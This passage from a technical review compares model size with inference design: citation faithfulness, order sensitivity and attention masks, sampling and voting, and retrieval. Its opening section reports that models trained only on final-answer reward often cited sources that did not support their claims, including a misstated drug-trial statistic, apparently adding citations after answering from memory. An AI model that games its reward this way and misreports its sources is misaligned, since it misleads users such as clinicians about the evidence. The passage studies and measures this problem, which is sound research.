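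Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, tested that possibility directly at two sizes. Their models searched medical sources, wrote a summary with citations and answered a question. One version earned its reward from the final answer only. Another earned credit for a correct answer only if its cited sources supported every claim:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}.$$

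Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average support for the claims, or −0.5 if any claim's support is 0.7 or less, so well-supported claims cannot make up for an invented one. The last two terms reward relevant searches and penalize excessive searching. The table gives accuracy and the share of claims that had no citation or whose cited source did not support them.

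| Training | 7B, accuracy | 7B, unsupported claims | 14B, accuracy | 14B, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 73.5% | 15.2% |
| Reward for the final answer | 74.6% | 31.8% | 77.8% | 30.5% |
| Reward that requires support | 75.1% | 4.7% | 78.4% | 4.3% |

Doubling the model's size reduced the share of unsupported claims by at most about one percentage point. Rewarding only the final answer nearly doubled that share at both sizes, while accuracy rose. The reward that required support cut it by more than two-thirds from the starting level without lowering accuracy. GPT-4o, using the same search tools, had an accuracy of 84%, higher than either trained model, but 8.8% of its claims were unsupported.

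Checking only whether a model's answer is correct can miss grounding failures. In one case, a model trained only on final answers correctly recommended the drug empagliflozin for a patient with diabetes and heart disease. It added that a trial had found 38% fewer major cardiovascular events, but it hadn't retrieved the trial. The trial found 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths and 14% fewer major cardiovascular events.

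Chen and colleagues also replaced the 7-billion-parameter models' search results with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 5 points in the version trained on final answers and by 17 points in the version whose training required support. The first version had evidently learned to answer mostly from memory and add citations afterward.

Both sizes come from one model family, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Still, the result makes training objectives a third factor alongside size and inference design.

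### Leading models on document tests

FACTS Grounding tests how well models answer requests from a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2024) described the first version, in which three language models judged 1,719 responses. They checked whether a response addressed the request and then whether the document supported the response. An evasive answer fails even if everything in it is true, so a low score can reflect evasive answers as well as unsupported claims.

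Google DeepMind (2025) later published results for an updated version, and tests of other skills. The table shows scores from *The FACTS Leaderboard* for answers based on a document and for answers from memory.

| Model | Supplied document | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
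| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Recall from memory and faithfulness to a supplied document improve separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper of the two Gemini 2.5 models, scores about half as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory but only 4 points lower with a document. Gemini 3 Pro gained 13 points on memory over its predecessor and lost 5 on documents. The companies do not disclose these models' sizes, but the pattern fits the other evidence that scale increases knowledge more reliably than faithfulness. These scores date from December 2025 and do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

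Since 2023, Vectara, a retrieval software company, has tracked how often models add unsupported information to summaries. Its newer FaithJudge leaderboard uses a language model as the judge and shows it examples of human annotations. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Size did not predict the order among open models: Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a rate of 17.0%, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion 16.4%, and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion 20.7%. Vectara has also built a harder summarization test for models of the GPT-5 generation, based on articles it keeps private.

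Small score differences on such leaderboards mean little because the automated judges make mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the paper behind Vectara's rankings, reports that specialized detectors and language models used as judges still have difficulty identifying hallucinations accurately.

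## Removing order sensitivity at a fixed model size

Rewording the prompt did little to stop flips in Facet-Probe, but an operator who can change a model's attention mask can remove order sensitivity without using a larger model. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues compared this change with seven other remedies and measured models of several sizes. Their study is the most direct comparison of how model size and inference design affect order sensitivity.

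### Models that choose from a list

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) covers decision models, which run over the input only once and return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. The most probable option is the answer, and its probability is the model's confidence.

Developers use decision models for quick choices inside larger systems, such as which tool an agent should call next. Often nobody reviews the choice, and the software that supplies the options may list them in a different order each time. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) notes that Jev, a closed decision model from TypeSafe AI, leans toward the first option, according to Jev's documentation. Decision models also can't write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, a method that narrowed many position gaps in chatbots.

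### An audit of ten models

Liu and colleagues tested eight open decision models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and two closed ones, Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. The seven datasets included exam questions, web tasks in which the model picks the next element on a page, and requests that the model matches to one of up to 151 purposes. They presented each question with $K$ options in $K$ orders, chosen so that each option appeared once in each position.

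On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy when an answer had to be right in every order tested. The true losses are larger, because most orders were not tested. When the researchers gave one 4-billion-parameter model 300 MMLU questions in all 24 orders instead of four, its worst-case accuracy fell by another 5.3 points.

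The table shows averages over all seven datasets for six of the ten models.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Pairwise flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3-nano, 2.2B | 70.2% | 61.7% | 9.1% |
| d3-mini, 4.5B | 78.9% | 72.7% | 5.9% |
| Elephant, 9B | 82.4% | 75.3% | 5.7% |
| Mammoth, 27B | 86.8% | 82.2% | 4.1% |
| Jev, size undisclosed | 82.1% | 73.0% | 6.0% |
| OpenAI Decisions API, size undisclosed | 76.3% | 53.4% | 16.3% |

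The two d3 models come from one developer, and Elephant and Mammoth from another. Within each pair, the larger model flips less.

On MMLU-Pro, size reduces order sensitivity more than the three-point difference between the two models suggests. Reordering lowered the score of Mammoth (27 billion parameters) by 10.4 points and that of d3-nano (2.2 billion) by 13.3. But d3-nano averaged only about 40%, so it lost a third of its correct answers, while Mammoth averaged 77% and lost about an eighth. Mammoth, the largest model, is still quite sensitive to order.

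Longer option lists produced much larger losses. On the same 200 requests, the OpenAI API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44.2% with 151. Part of this gap arises because a question with 151 options must be answered correctly in 151 orders rather than 4. That effect can be large. The 1.7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained lost 10.7 points on the 151-option test and 4.9 on a test with mostly four options, even though its answers differed between two random orders less often on the long list (4.3% of pairs) than on the short one (6.4%).

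Small instabilities also add up over a task. In web tasks with at least five steps, Mammoth kept 88.8% of its average success at the first step but only 53.8% by the fifth. By the tenth step, even the most stable model had a 46.6% chance of taking different paths under two orders. If flips are independent, a rate of about 6% per step would produce that.

### Eight remedies on one model

To compare remedies fairly, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 891,107 multiple-choice examples and applied each remedy to it or to a copy trained on the same data. The accuracy drop in the table is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, in points.

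| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop | Pairwise flip rate | Runs per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9% | 10.4 | 12.7% | 1 |
| Dividing out position preference | 67.9% | 12.5 | 13.0% | 1, plus extra runs on 5% of questions |
| One temperature per position | 68.0% | 10.4 | 12.6% | 1 |
| Training on shuffled orders, two epochs | 68.6% | 9.8 | 11.6% | 1 |
| Averaging over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 4.7% | 8 |
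| Filtering, then averaging over rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 0% | 4.8 on MMLU, 98.1 with 151 options |
| Separate encoding | 60.5% | 0 | 0% | one short run per option, plus one |
| Tree attention added after training | 66.8% | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Tree attention used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 0% | 1 |

The eighth remedy, averaging over rotations of the full list, is missing because it was too expensive to test on the two longest lists.

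Calibration adjusts the output probabilities and leaves the model alone. One version, called PriDe, runs 5% of the questions in several orders to estimate $\hat\pi_k$, the model's general preference for position $k$. It then corrects the probability of whatever option is in that position:

$$\tilde p_k \propto \frac{p_k}{\hat\pi_k}.$$

The other version fits a separate temperature for each position, which makes the probabilities there sharper or flatter. Both versions apply the same correction to every question, so neither can help a model that favors the first option on some questions and the last on others, as this one seems to. The training data also spread right answers evenly across positions, which probably left little general preference to remove. Calibration might help more with a model that consistently favors one position.

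Training on shuffled orders, with a new order for every question in each epoch (one pass through the data), lowered the drop only from 10.4 points to 9.8 after two epochs and 9.5 after four. A control model trained on the same fixed orders in all four epochs had a drop of 14.2 points, so shuffling did help, but repeating the data made the model more order-sensitive and canceled most of the benefit. Repetition also lowered accuracy on the three datasets not used in training, from 59.5% to 57.1% after four epochs of shuffling.

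Ensembling over orders works more reliably but converges slowly. The drop was 7.0 points with two random orders, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight. These figures are close to $10.4/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ orders, the usual rate at which averaging reduces random variation. At that rate, reducing the drop to one point would take about 100 runs per question.

$K$ rotations are enough to put every option in every position once, but the options keep the same neighbors. On MMLU-Pro, ten rotations left a larger drop than eight random orders did (8.7 points against 7.8). The result also depends on the starting order, because the 24 orders of four options form six groups of four rotations, and the input order determines which group the model reads. *IJev* (2026) removes this dependence by first putting the options in a fixed order that doesn't depend on the input order. It then reorders them by the model's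 own probabilities and repeats the process.

The filtering method, from *Consider, Then Choose*, first has the model judge each option alone with a yes-or-no question. The software keeps the options that together hold 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three, and averages over rotations of this shortlist. The input order has no effect because the model scores each option alone and those scores set the order of the shortlist. With 151 options, however, the shortlist averaged about 97, and the median answer took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for an ordinary run.

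Separate encoding processes the question and each option in different runs and compares the results at the end. This also makes the answer exactly invariant to option order, but the model processes each option without access to the question. When asked which item does *not* belong to the family of electromagnetic waves, it picked X-rays instead of sound. On 205 such negated questions, it scored 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the unmodified model.

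### How tree attention works

Tree attention lets each option attend to the question but not to the other options. Suppose the question is "Which city is in Italy", the options are "New York", "Rome" and "Buenos Aires", and each word is one token.

| Token in | Can use | Position numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | earlier words of the question | 1 to 5 |
| "New York" | question, earlier words of "New York" | 6, 7 |
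| "Rome" | question | 6 |
| "Buenos Aires" | question, earlier words of "Buenos Aires" | 6, 7 |
| Final token | everything | 8 |

Each token can also use itself. Here, whether "Rome" comes first or second affects neither its position number nor whether it can use "New York". Under an ordinary causal mask, its position number would change, and it could use "New York" only if it came second.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Before the first layer, each hidden state encodes only its own token, so it doesn't depend on the order of the options. If the states of the question and option tokens are still the same in every order after some number of layers, they are also the same after the next layer, because each of these tokens attends to the same tokens, with the same states and position numbers, in every order. The order of the options therefore doesn't affect these states at any layer.

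The final token draws on all the options, but only through a sum:

$$h_r \leftarrow h_r + a_{rr}v_r + \sum_{j \in \text{question}} a_{rj}v_j + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\;\sum_{j \in \text{option } k} a_{rj}v_j.$$

Reordering the options rearranges the terms of the last sum but doesn't change the total. The weights $a_{rj}$ don't change either, because their denominator is also a sum over the same tokens. The model scores each option by comparing the final token's state with the state at the end of that option. Both states are the same in every order, so the score is too.

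Computers round their sums, so adding the same terms in a different order can change the last digits. With 16-bit numbers, at most 0.06% of pairs of orders gave different answers on any dataset, and with 32-bit numbers none did.

The effect comes mainly from the mask, which isolates the options from one another, rather than from the shared position numbers. Amit (2026) found this in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, which tested the same idea on Gemma and Qwen3 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

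The method adds little computing time for short inputs. Training steps took about 20% longer than with an ordinary mask, and the median answer on MMLU-Pro took 39 milliseconds instead of 36. With long documents, the median rose from 413 to 598 milliseconds.

### The mask and a larger model compared

At 1.7 billion parameters, training with tree attention raised worst-case accuracy from 57.5% to 67.9% and left average accuracy at 67.9%. A 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained with the same mask, data and recipe scored 74.3% on both measures. So the mask added 10.4 points of worst-case accuracy by closing the gap between orders, and the larger model added another 6.4 by answering more questions correctly.

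By this measure, the mask has about the same effect as quadrupling the model's size. This estimate is weak because it rests on only two sizes, and Liu and colleagues did not train a 4-billion-parameter model with an ordinary mask, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap size alone would have closed. The released models suggest that size would close some of the gap. With an ordinary mask and different training data, d3-mini has a worst-case accuracy of 72.7%, not significantly different from that of the 4-billion-parameter tree model, and its average accuracy is 4.6 points higher. Mammoth is order-sensitive, but even its worst-case accuracy is almost eight points higher than the tree model's.

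The 10.4 points also reflect consistency, not knowledge. An operator could make the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model order-invariant with almost no extra computation by sorting the options alphabetically before every run, so that every input order produces the same prompt. If alphabetical order is unrelated to which option is right, worst-case accuracy would be about 67.9%, the same as with tree attention. But unlike tree attention, which removes the model's position preferences, sorting would leave them in place, so renaming an option could move it and change the answer.

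### Earlier masks for sets of options

Tree attention closely follows Set-Based Prompting, which *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) applied to already trained GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models. Set-Based Prompting uses the same kind of mask and position numbers and requires no training. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, every model except the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3 stayed within the range of its accuracy under two ordinary orders. On MMLU, the Llama 2 models scored about as well as in a typical order, but the Llama 3 models scored about as low as in their worst order.

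McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggested three reasons for such losses: the network does less computation, the model can no longer use earlier options when it processes later ones, and it has never seen inputs in this format. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, tested the third by training 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on prompts in the format. They then compared the trained and original models on CommonsenseQA, which was not in the training data. The trained models scored higher without any order information than the original models did with it, even though the original models got credit for a question if either of two orders gave the right answer.

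The training objective mattered a great deal. Ordinary training, which only raises the probability of the right answer, lowered accuracy. The successful version used the loss

$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - (p - \max_i n_i)\big),$$

where $p$ is the average log-probability per token of the right answer and $n_i$ is that of wrong answer $i$. The loss reaches zero only when the right answer leads every wrong one by the margin $m$.

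*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) also removed the causal mask from the rest of the prompt. Options still can't attend to one another directly, but the question can now attend to all of them, and in the next layer each option can attend to the question. Information about one option can therefore reach another indirectly. The result is still order-invariant because every option has the same access.

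Two parts of this design, added in turn, raised the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options. With neither a causal mask nor position numbers, the model had no information about word order and scored 32.1%, not far above guessing. Position numbers that restart at each option raised this to 51.3%. But the model still had no information about which words belonged together, so it couldn't distinguish "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great". Masking the options from one another fixed this and raised accuracy to 57.8%.

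After extra training on general instructions, the Set-LLM version scored 65.0% in every order. The ordinary version with the same extra training averaged 56.3%, with a worst-case accuracy of 26.9%. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets, Set-LLM had higher average accuracy than the ordinary model in 18 of 20 cases. In 16 of 20, a single Set-LLM run also beat a majority vote over many orders, usually every possible order. These models were all trained separately for each dataset, so the results don't show that a general chatbot would gain as much.

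### Letting the options see each other

Isolating the options is risky when the task is to compare them. *Consider, Then Choose* argues that isolation tends to reduce accuracy, but Liu and colleagues found no overall loss after training. The network can still compare the options at the final token, after encoding them, which may be enough for exam questions.

It may not be enough for judging two long answers. PINE, the method proposed in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, lets documents or answers attend to one another in both directions. It also replaces the position numbers set by the input order. When a document attends to the others, it is numbered last, and the documents most relevant to it are numbered closest to it. Relevance is scored using attention computed without position numbers, so the scores don't depend on the input order either.

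On RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 66.9% over the two fixed orders. PINE scored 66.7%, and a mask that isolated the responses scored 61.7%. None of these versions had extra training, so isolation may not explain the whole five-point loss.

The paper's claim that PINE also improves judgment has weaker support. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the paper reports gains of 8.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 8.7 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. These gains are measured against a run that randomly mixed the order of the responses, which should score about halfway between the two fixed orders. But the 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.3% on the mixed run, lower than with the better response always first (80.3%) or always second (66.0%). Measured against the average of the two fixed orders, the gains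 shrink to about 0.3 and 3.6 points.

The same tests are further evidence that size doesn't reliably remove position preferences. On the whole benchmark, the position of the better response changed Qwen1.5's accuracy by 1.8 points at 7 billion parameters and by 11.5 points at 110 billion. The 1.8-billion-parameter version had a gap of almost 30 points in the opposite direction.

PINE also took about twice as long as an ordinary run with two responses and eight times as long with 20 documents, although the researchers hadn't optimized the code. In a document test with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, PINE scored 1.2 points above the average for ordinary runs with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20.

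### Combining whole rankings

All these masks require access to the model's internals, which users of closed models don't have. They can still ensemble over orders. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, extended this from single answers to rankings, with a method called permutation self-consistency. The software shuffles a list 20 times and has the model rank it each time. It then looks for the ranking $\bar\sigma$ that disagrees least with the 20 results $\hat\sigma_i$:

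$$\bar\sigma = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{20} d(\hat\sigma_i, \sigma),$$

where $d$ counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders.

The table shows results for Llama 2 on three sorting tasks with 100 lists each. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random ranking scores about zero.

| Model | Arithmetic, one order | Arithmetic, 20 orders | Words, one order | Words, 20 orders | Sentences, one order | Sentences, 20 orders |
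|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8.7 | 24.2 | 41.3 | 59.9 | 6.1 | 21.3 |
| 13B | 16.7 | 26.0 | 65.4 | 78.8 | 42.7 | 46.8 |
| 70B | 27.9 | 31.3 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 |

Ensembling helps at every size and usually helps smaller models more, but it generally does not make up for a smaller model's size on these tasks. Combining 20 runs of the 7-billion-parameter model takes about twice the computation of one 70-billion-parameter run but scores lower on all three tasks. The 13-billion-parameter model with 20 orders beats a single run of the largest model only at sorting words. Five orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit of 20 on average.

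GPT-4 improved less, by 2% to 7% of its original scores. On a harder task, ranking 20 passages by relevance to a search query, the method raised its score from 60.9 to 64.9 on one set of queries and from 57.8 to 62.5 on another.

### Where invariance does not help

Liu and colleagues counted a web task as successful only if every step was right. By that measure, the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed an average of 2.8% of tasks with or without tree attention, but the tree attention mask raised the share it completed under every order from 1.3% to 2.8%. Mammoth completed 10.3% under every order without the mask.

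Some orders also carry meaning. The option "all of the above" refers to its position, and messages in a conversation or steps in a recipe make little sense as an unordered set. An operator therefore has to mark which parts of an input are interchangeable. McIlroy-Young and colleagues removed the usual option numbers because the label "2" still indicates an option's place in the list. Putting the numbers back improved accuracy but broke the guarantee that the order of the options doesn't affect the output.

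With documents, it may be better to remove only some of the order sensitivity. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues hid an answer in one of ten documents, treating the documents as a few unordered groups worked better than processing all ten in parallel. More parallel branches reduce the effect of order but make the input less like anything the model saw in training.

The evidence for exact invariance without a loss of accuracy comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained to choose from short lists of answers or labels. None of these studies trained a frontier chatbot with such a mask. It is unclear whether the result would hold for models that write long answers, especially when those answers depend on comparing several documents.

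## Trading parameters for computation or retrieval at answer time

An operator who wants better answers from the same model can use more computation on each question or give the model documents to read. On some tasks, either change improves answers as much as increasing the number of parameters tenfold or more. On others, it barely helps. A method that produces more correct answers also doesn't necessarily make the model more reliable.

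### Repeated sampling, voting and search

Repeated sampling means running the same prompt several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If each try is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one right answer in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 97% | nearly 100% |
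| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The operator still has to find the right answer among the tries. Software can run a program against tests or check a formal proof, but it can't check most factual claims this way. Picking a try at random gives the right answer with probability $p$, no matter how many tries there are.

An imperfect checker also sets a limit. Suppose 5% of tries are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is then right with probability

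$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.51,$$

and further tries do not improve this.

Majority voting needs no checker, but it works only if the model's most common answer is the right one. If each try at a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 independent tries is right 75% of the time. When each try is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 25%. If a model has learned a falsehood, voting will therefore tend to confirm it.

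The tries also have to fail independently. Suppose a model averages 30% over a test. If it has a 30% chance on every question, ten tries include a right answer 97% of the time. If it always gets the same 30% of questions right and the rest wrong, ten tries still succeed on only 30%. A spread of chances between these extremes (a Beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.7) gives 62%. Position preferences are a shared error of this kind, because every try has the options in the same order. Asking in several orders, instead of repeating one, can average them out.

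Search with a verifier saves computation by scoring partial solutions and continuing only the promising ones. Longer reasoning puts the extra tokens into a single answer, where later steps can build on or correct earlier ones.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that early work raised accuracy on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% by voting over 40 written-out solutions, a method known as self-consistency. In 2024, Snell and colleagues and Brown and colleagues found that smaller models could match or beat larger ones when given more computation per question. Snell and colleagues recommended using little computation on easy questions and more on hard ones.

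### Smaller models with more training and more tries

The 2024 studies started from models that already existed. If a developer knows in advance that users will sample a model many times, a different size may be best from the start. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, from April 2026, adds the number of tries to the law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}.$$

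Here $L$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability that at least one of $k$ tries is right, and $G$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, and $k$ tries take about $2Nk$ operations per token. If both compute budgets are fixed, a model with half the parameters can train on twice as much text and make twice as many tries. A second version of the law predicts the success rate directly and lets the chance of success vary between questions.

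The researchers fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They also compared small models trained for an unusually long time with models from a standard set, giving both groups the same training and answer budgets. The table shows five of the eight tasks, with the number of tries calculated from the answer budget.

| Task | Small model | Tries | At least one right | Standard model | Tries | At least one right |
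|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing last word (LAMBADA) | 37M | 27 | 49.9% | 455M | 2 | 27.3% |
| Simple reasoning | 37M | 27 | 57.9% | 901M | 1 | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 84M | 12 | 14.6% | 901M | 1 | 5.8% |
| Everyday cause and effect | 37M | 27 | 8.1% | 901M | 1 | 1.4% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 149M | 7 | 0.14% | 611M | 2 | 0.07% |

The small models had higher success rates than the larger ones on all eight tasks, with about a quarter to a twenty-fourth of the parameters. But a try counts only if someone can recognize that it is right, so a user without a way to check answers would benefit much less. Even the small models succeeded less than 2% of the time on three tasks. After fine-tuning on SciQ, a set of science questions, success rates were much higher and the relative lead was smaller, with 66.8% for an 84-million-parameter model and 57.6% for one with 347 million.

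The models differed in training data as well as in number of tries. On this budget, the 37-million-parameter model could train on about 115 billion tokens, or roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter. The 901-million-parameter model could train on only about 5 tokens per parameter, well below the usual 20. The comparison therefore trades parameters for both more training data and more sampling, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

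For larger budgets, both versions of the law predict that the best models are much smaller and trained for much longer than under the 20-token rule. These forecasts extend to training budgets about 400,000 times the largest in the experiments. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits differed widely when extrapolated by a factor of only 300, so the general advice to train smaller models for longer is more credible than any particular model size.

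### Comparing strategies on eight models

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested ways to use computation at answer time in eight open models with at least 32 billion parameters. The questions came from three AIME mathematics contests and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One strategy took a majority vote over eight answers. Another started eight answers and kept the first to finish. A third, beam search, kept the eight most probable partial answers at each step and extended them.

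| Model | AIME 2024, vote | AIME 2024, first finished | AIME 2024, beam | GPQA, vote | GPQA, first finished | GPQA, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 90.0% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 80.0% | 83.3% | 60.0% | 64.6% | 52.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning training | 83.3% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat, no reasoning training | 43.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 56.6% |
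| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 74.2% | 73.7% | 72.2% |

No strategy was best in every combination of model and test, but voting was best or tied for best in 25 of the 32. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for every type of model when computation is plentiful. Small differences on AIME 2024 mean little, because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

Wider beam search either lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. Beam search selects partial answers by their probability under the model, without a verifier, so it can discard an unusual but correct line of reasoning.

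Generating several answers in parallel and keeping the first to finish saves waiting time, but the published figures probably overstate how much computation it saves. For QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the first finished answer took 9,600 tokens on average. Eight parallel answers would have produced about 77,000 tokens by then, but the study reports 10,400, apparently because it leaves out most of the text in the unfinished answers.

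The link between longer reasoning and better answers varied by model. On hard problems, Qwen3 32B was right in 45% of its long answers and 22% of its short ones. DeepSeek-R1's short answers were right more often than its long ones, both on hard problems (61% against 48%) and on easy ones (95% against 72%). This doesn't prove that extra reasoning harms R1, because a model may write more when it is already failing to solve the problem. The comparison reduced this problem by using only questions that had both long and short answers. Length limits could also have made some long answers fail. The limit was 5,000 tokens for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 32,000 for R1.

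### Retrieval in place of stored facts

Retrieval can save parameters because a model that reads a fact does not need to have memorized it. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a searchable collection of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers and other sources. For each question, their system retrieved three passages of up to 256 words and put them in the prompt.

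The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, retrieving from a datastore of 100 billion tokens, matched the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, which had no retrieval, on two tests of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A larger datastore put it ahead of the 12-billion-parameter model. Retrieval from the full datastore raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's score from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions.

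Building a datastore takes much less computation than training. A 177-million-parameter retriever processes each token once, which takes about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations for 100 billion tokens. Training the small Pythia on 300 billion tokens took about 50 times as many operations, and training the large one took 12 times as many as the small one.

The saving in computation at answer time is much smaller. Three passages add roughly 1,000 tokens to the prompt, while the 12-billion-parameter model needs about 12 times as much computation per token as the small model. If the rest of the prompt is about 90 tokens long, the small model with passages and the large model without them therefore need about the same amount of computation. For longer prompts, the small model needs less, not counting the search, which in this study compared the question with every passage in the datastore.

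Retrieval also failed to substitute for parameters on questions that require more than finding a fact. It raised Llama 2 7B from 45.8% to 49.3% on MMLU and from 36.6% to 39.4% on the medical exam MedQA, but it did not lift a smaller model above a larger one on either test. Pythia stayed near chance on both, even with 12 billion parameters and a large datastore. Shao and colleagues point out that their datastore may lack suitable textbooks and medical literature.

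### How the value of retrieval changes with size

The Pythia comparison gives documents only to the small model, but an operator can give them to a large one too. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, measured what retrieval adds at each size. They trained six models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text and built datastores from the same corpus. The main law subtracts a retrieval gain from the loss without retrieval, $P(N,D)$:

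$$L = P(N,D) - \frac{C\,\log(1+\eta r)}{n^{\delta}\,s^{\zeta}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters in billions, $r$ is the number of datastore tokens in billions, and $s$ is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by 10. $C$ and $\eta$ are fitted constants. A positive $\delta$ means larger models gain less, and a positive $\zeta$ means models with more training per parameter gain less. Both were positive on seven of nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions, $\delta$ was 0.60, so increasing the number of parameters tenfold, with the same training per parameter, cuts the gain to about a quarter.

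That law predicts how much probability the model gives to the right answer. When Singh and colleagues fitted it to the error rate on six multiple-choice tests instead, both exponents became negative on every test. Larger and better-trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval, even though the probability they gave to the right answer usually rose less.

The two results are compatible because a passage can make several options more likely at once. Suppose a passage about the Moon landings quadruples a small model's probability for the correct answer, "1972", from 0.1% to 0.4%, and for a wrong answer, "1969", from 0.2% to 0.8%. The model still picks 1969. A model that reads better might gain less probability overall but use the passage to tell the two dates apart.

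The researchers also report that the gain per billion datastore tokens falls with model size and largely levels off by 3 billion parameters. Part of this decline arises because larger models had larger datastores, so their gains were divided by more tokens. The same improvement is 100 times larger per token with a datastore of 30 million tokens than with one of 3 billion. A typical model got 91% of its largest measured gain from a datastore with one token per parameter, so most of the additional tokens added little.

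In these results, how much inference design matters relative to size varies across models and tasks. Retrieval helped Pythia on factual questions as much as a twelvefold increase in parameters, but on MMLU it did not close the gap between a smaller and a larger Llama. The multiple-choice results also suggest that size and retrieval often work better together than as substitutes, since the larger model may gain more accuracy from the same documents.

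### What has to come from training

One objection to these comparisons is that inference methods only draw on abilities the model gained in training. The sampling formula supports this objection in the extreme case, because a model with zero chance of solving a problem in one attempt still has zero chance over a million attempts.

The two DeepSeek models are a more realistic example. They are about the same size, but R1 has extra training in reasoning. On AIME 2024, voting over eight answers did not come close to making up for DeepSeek-Chat's lack of that training. DeepSeek-Chat scored 43.3% with the vote, while R1 scored 86.7% with the first answer to finish.

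Training also affects how well a model uses retrieved documents. OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters gained from retrieval on MMLU and MedQA, while the 12-billion-parameter Pythia barely did. Shao and colleagues suggest that OLMo gained more because its training data was larger and better. On the simpler factual tests, Pythia gained about as much as OLMo, so finding an answer in a passage seems to require much less training than reasoning with the passage.

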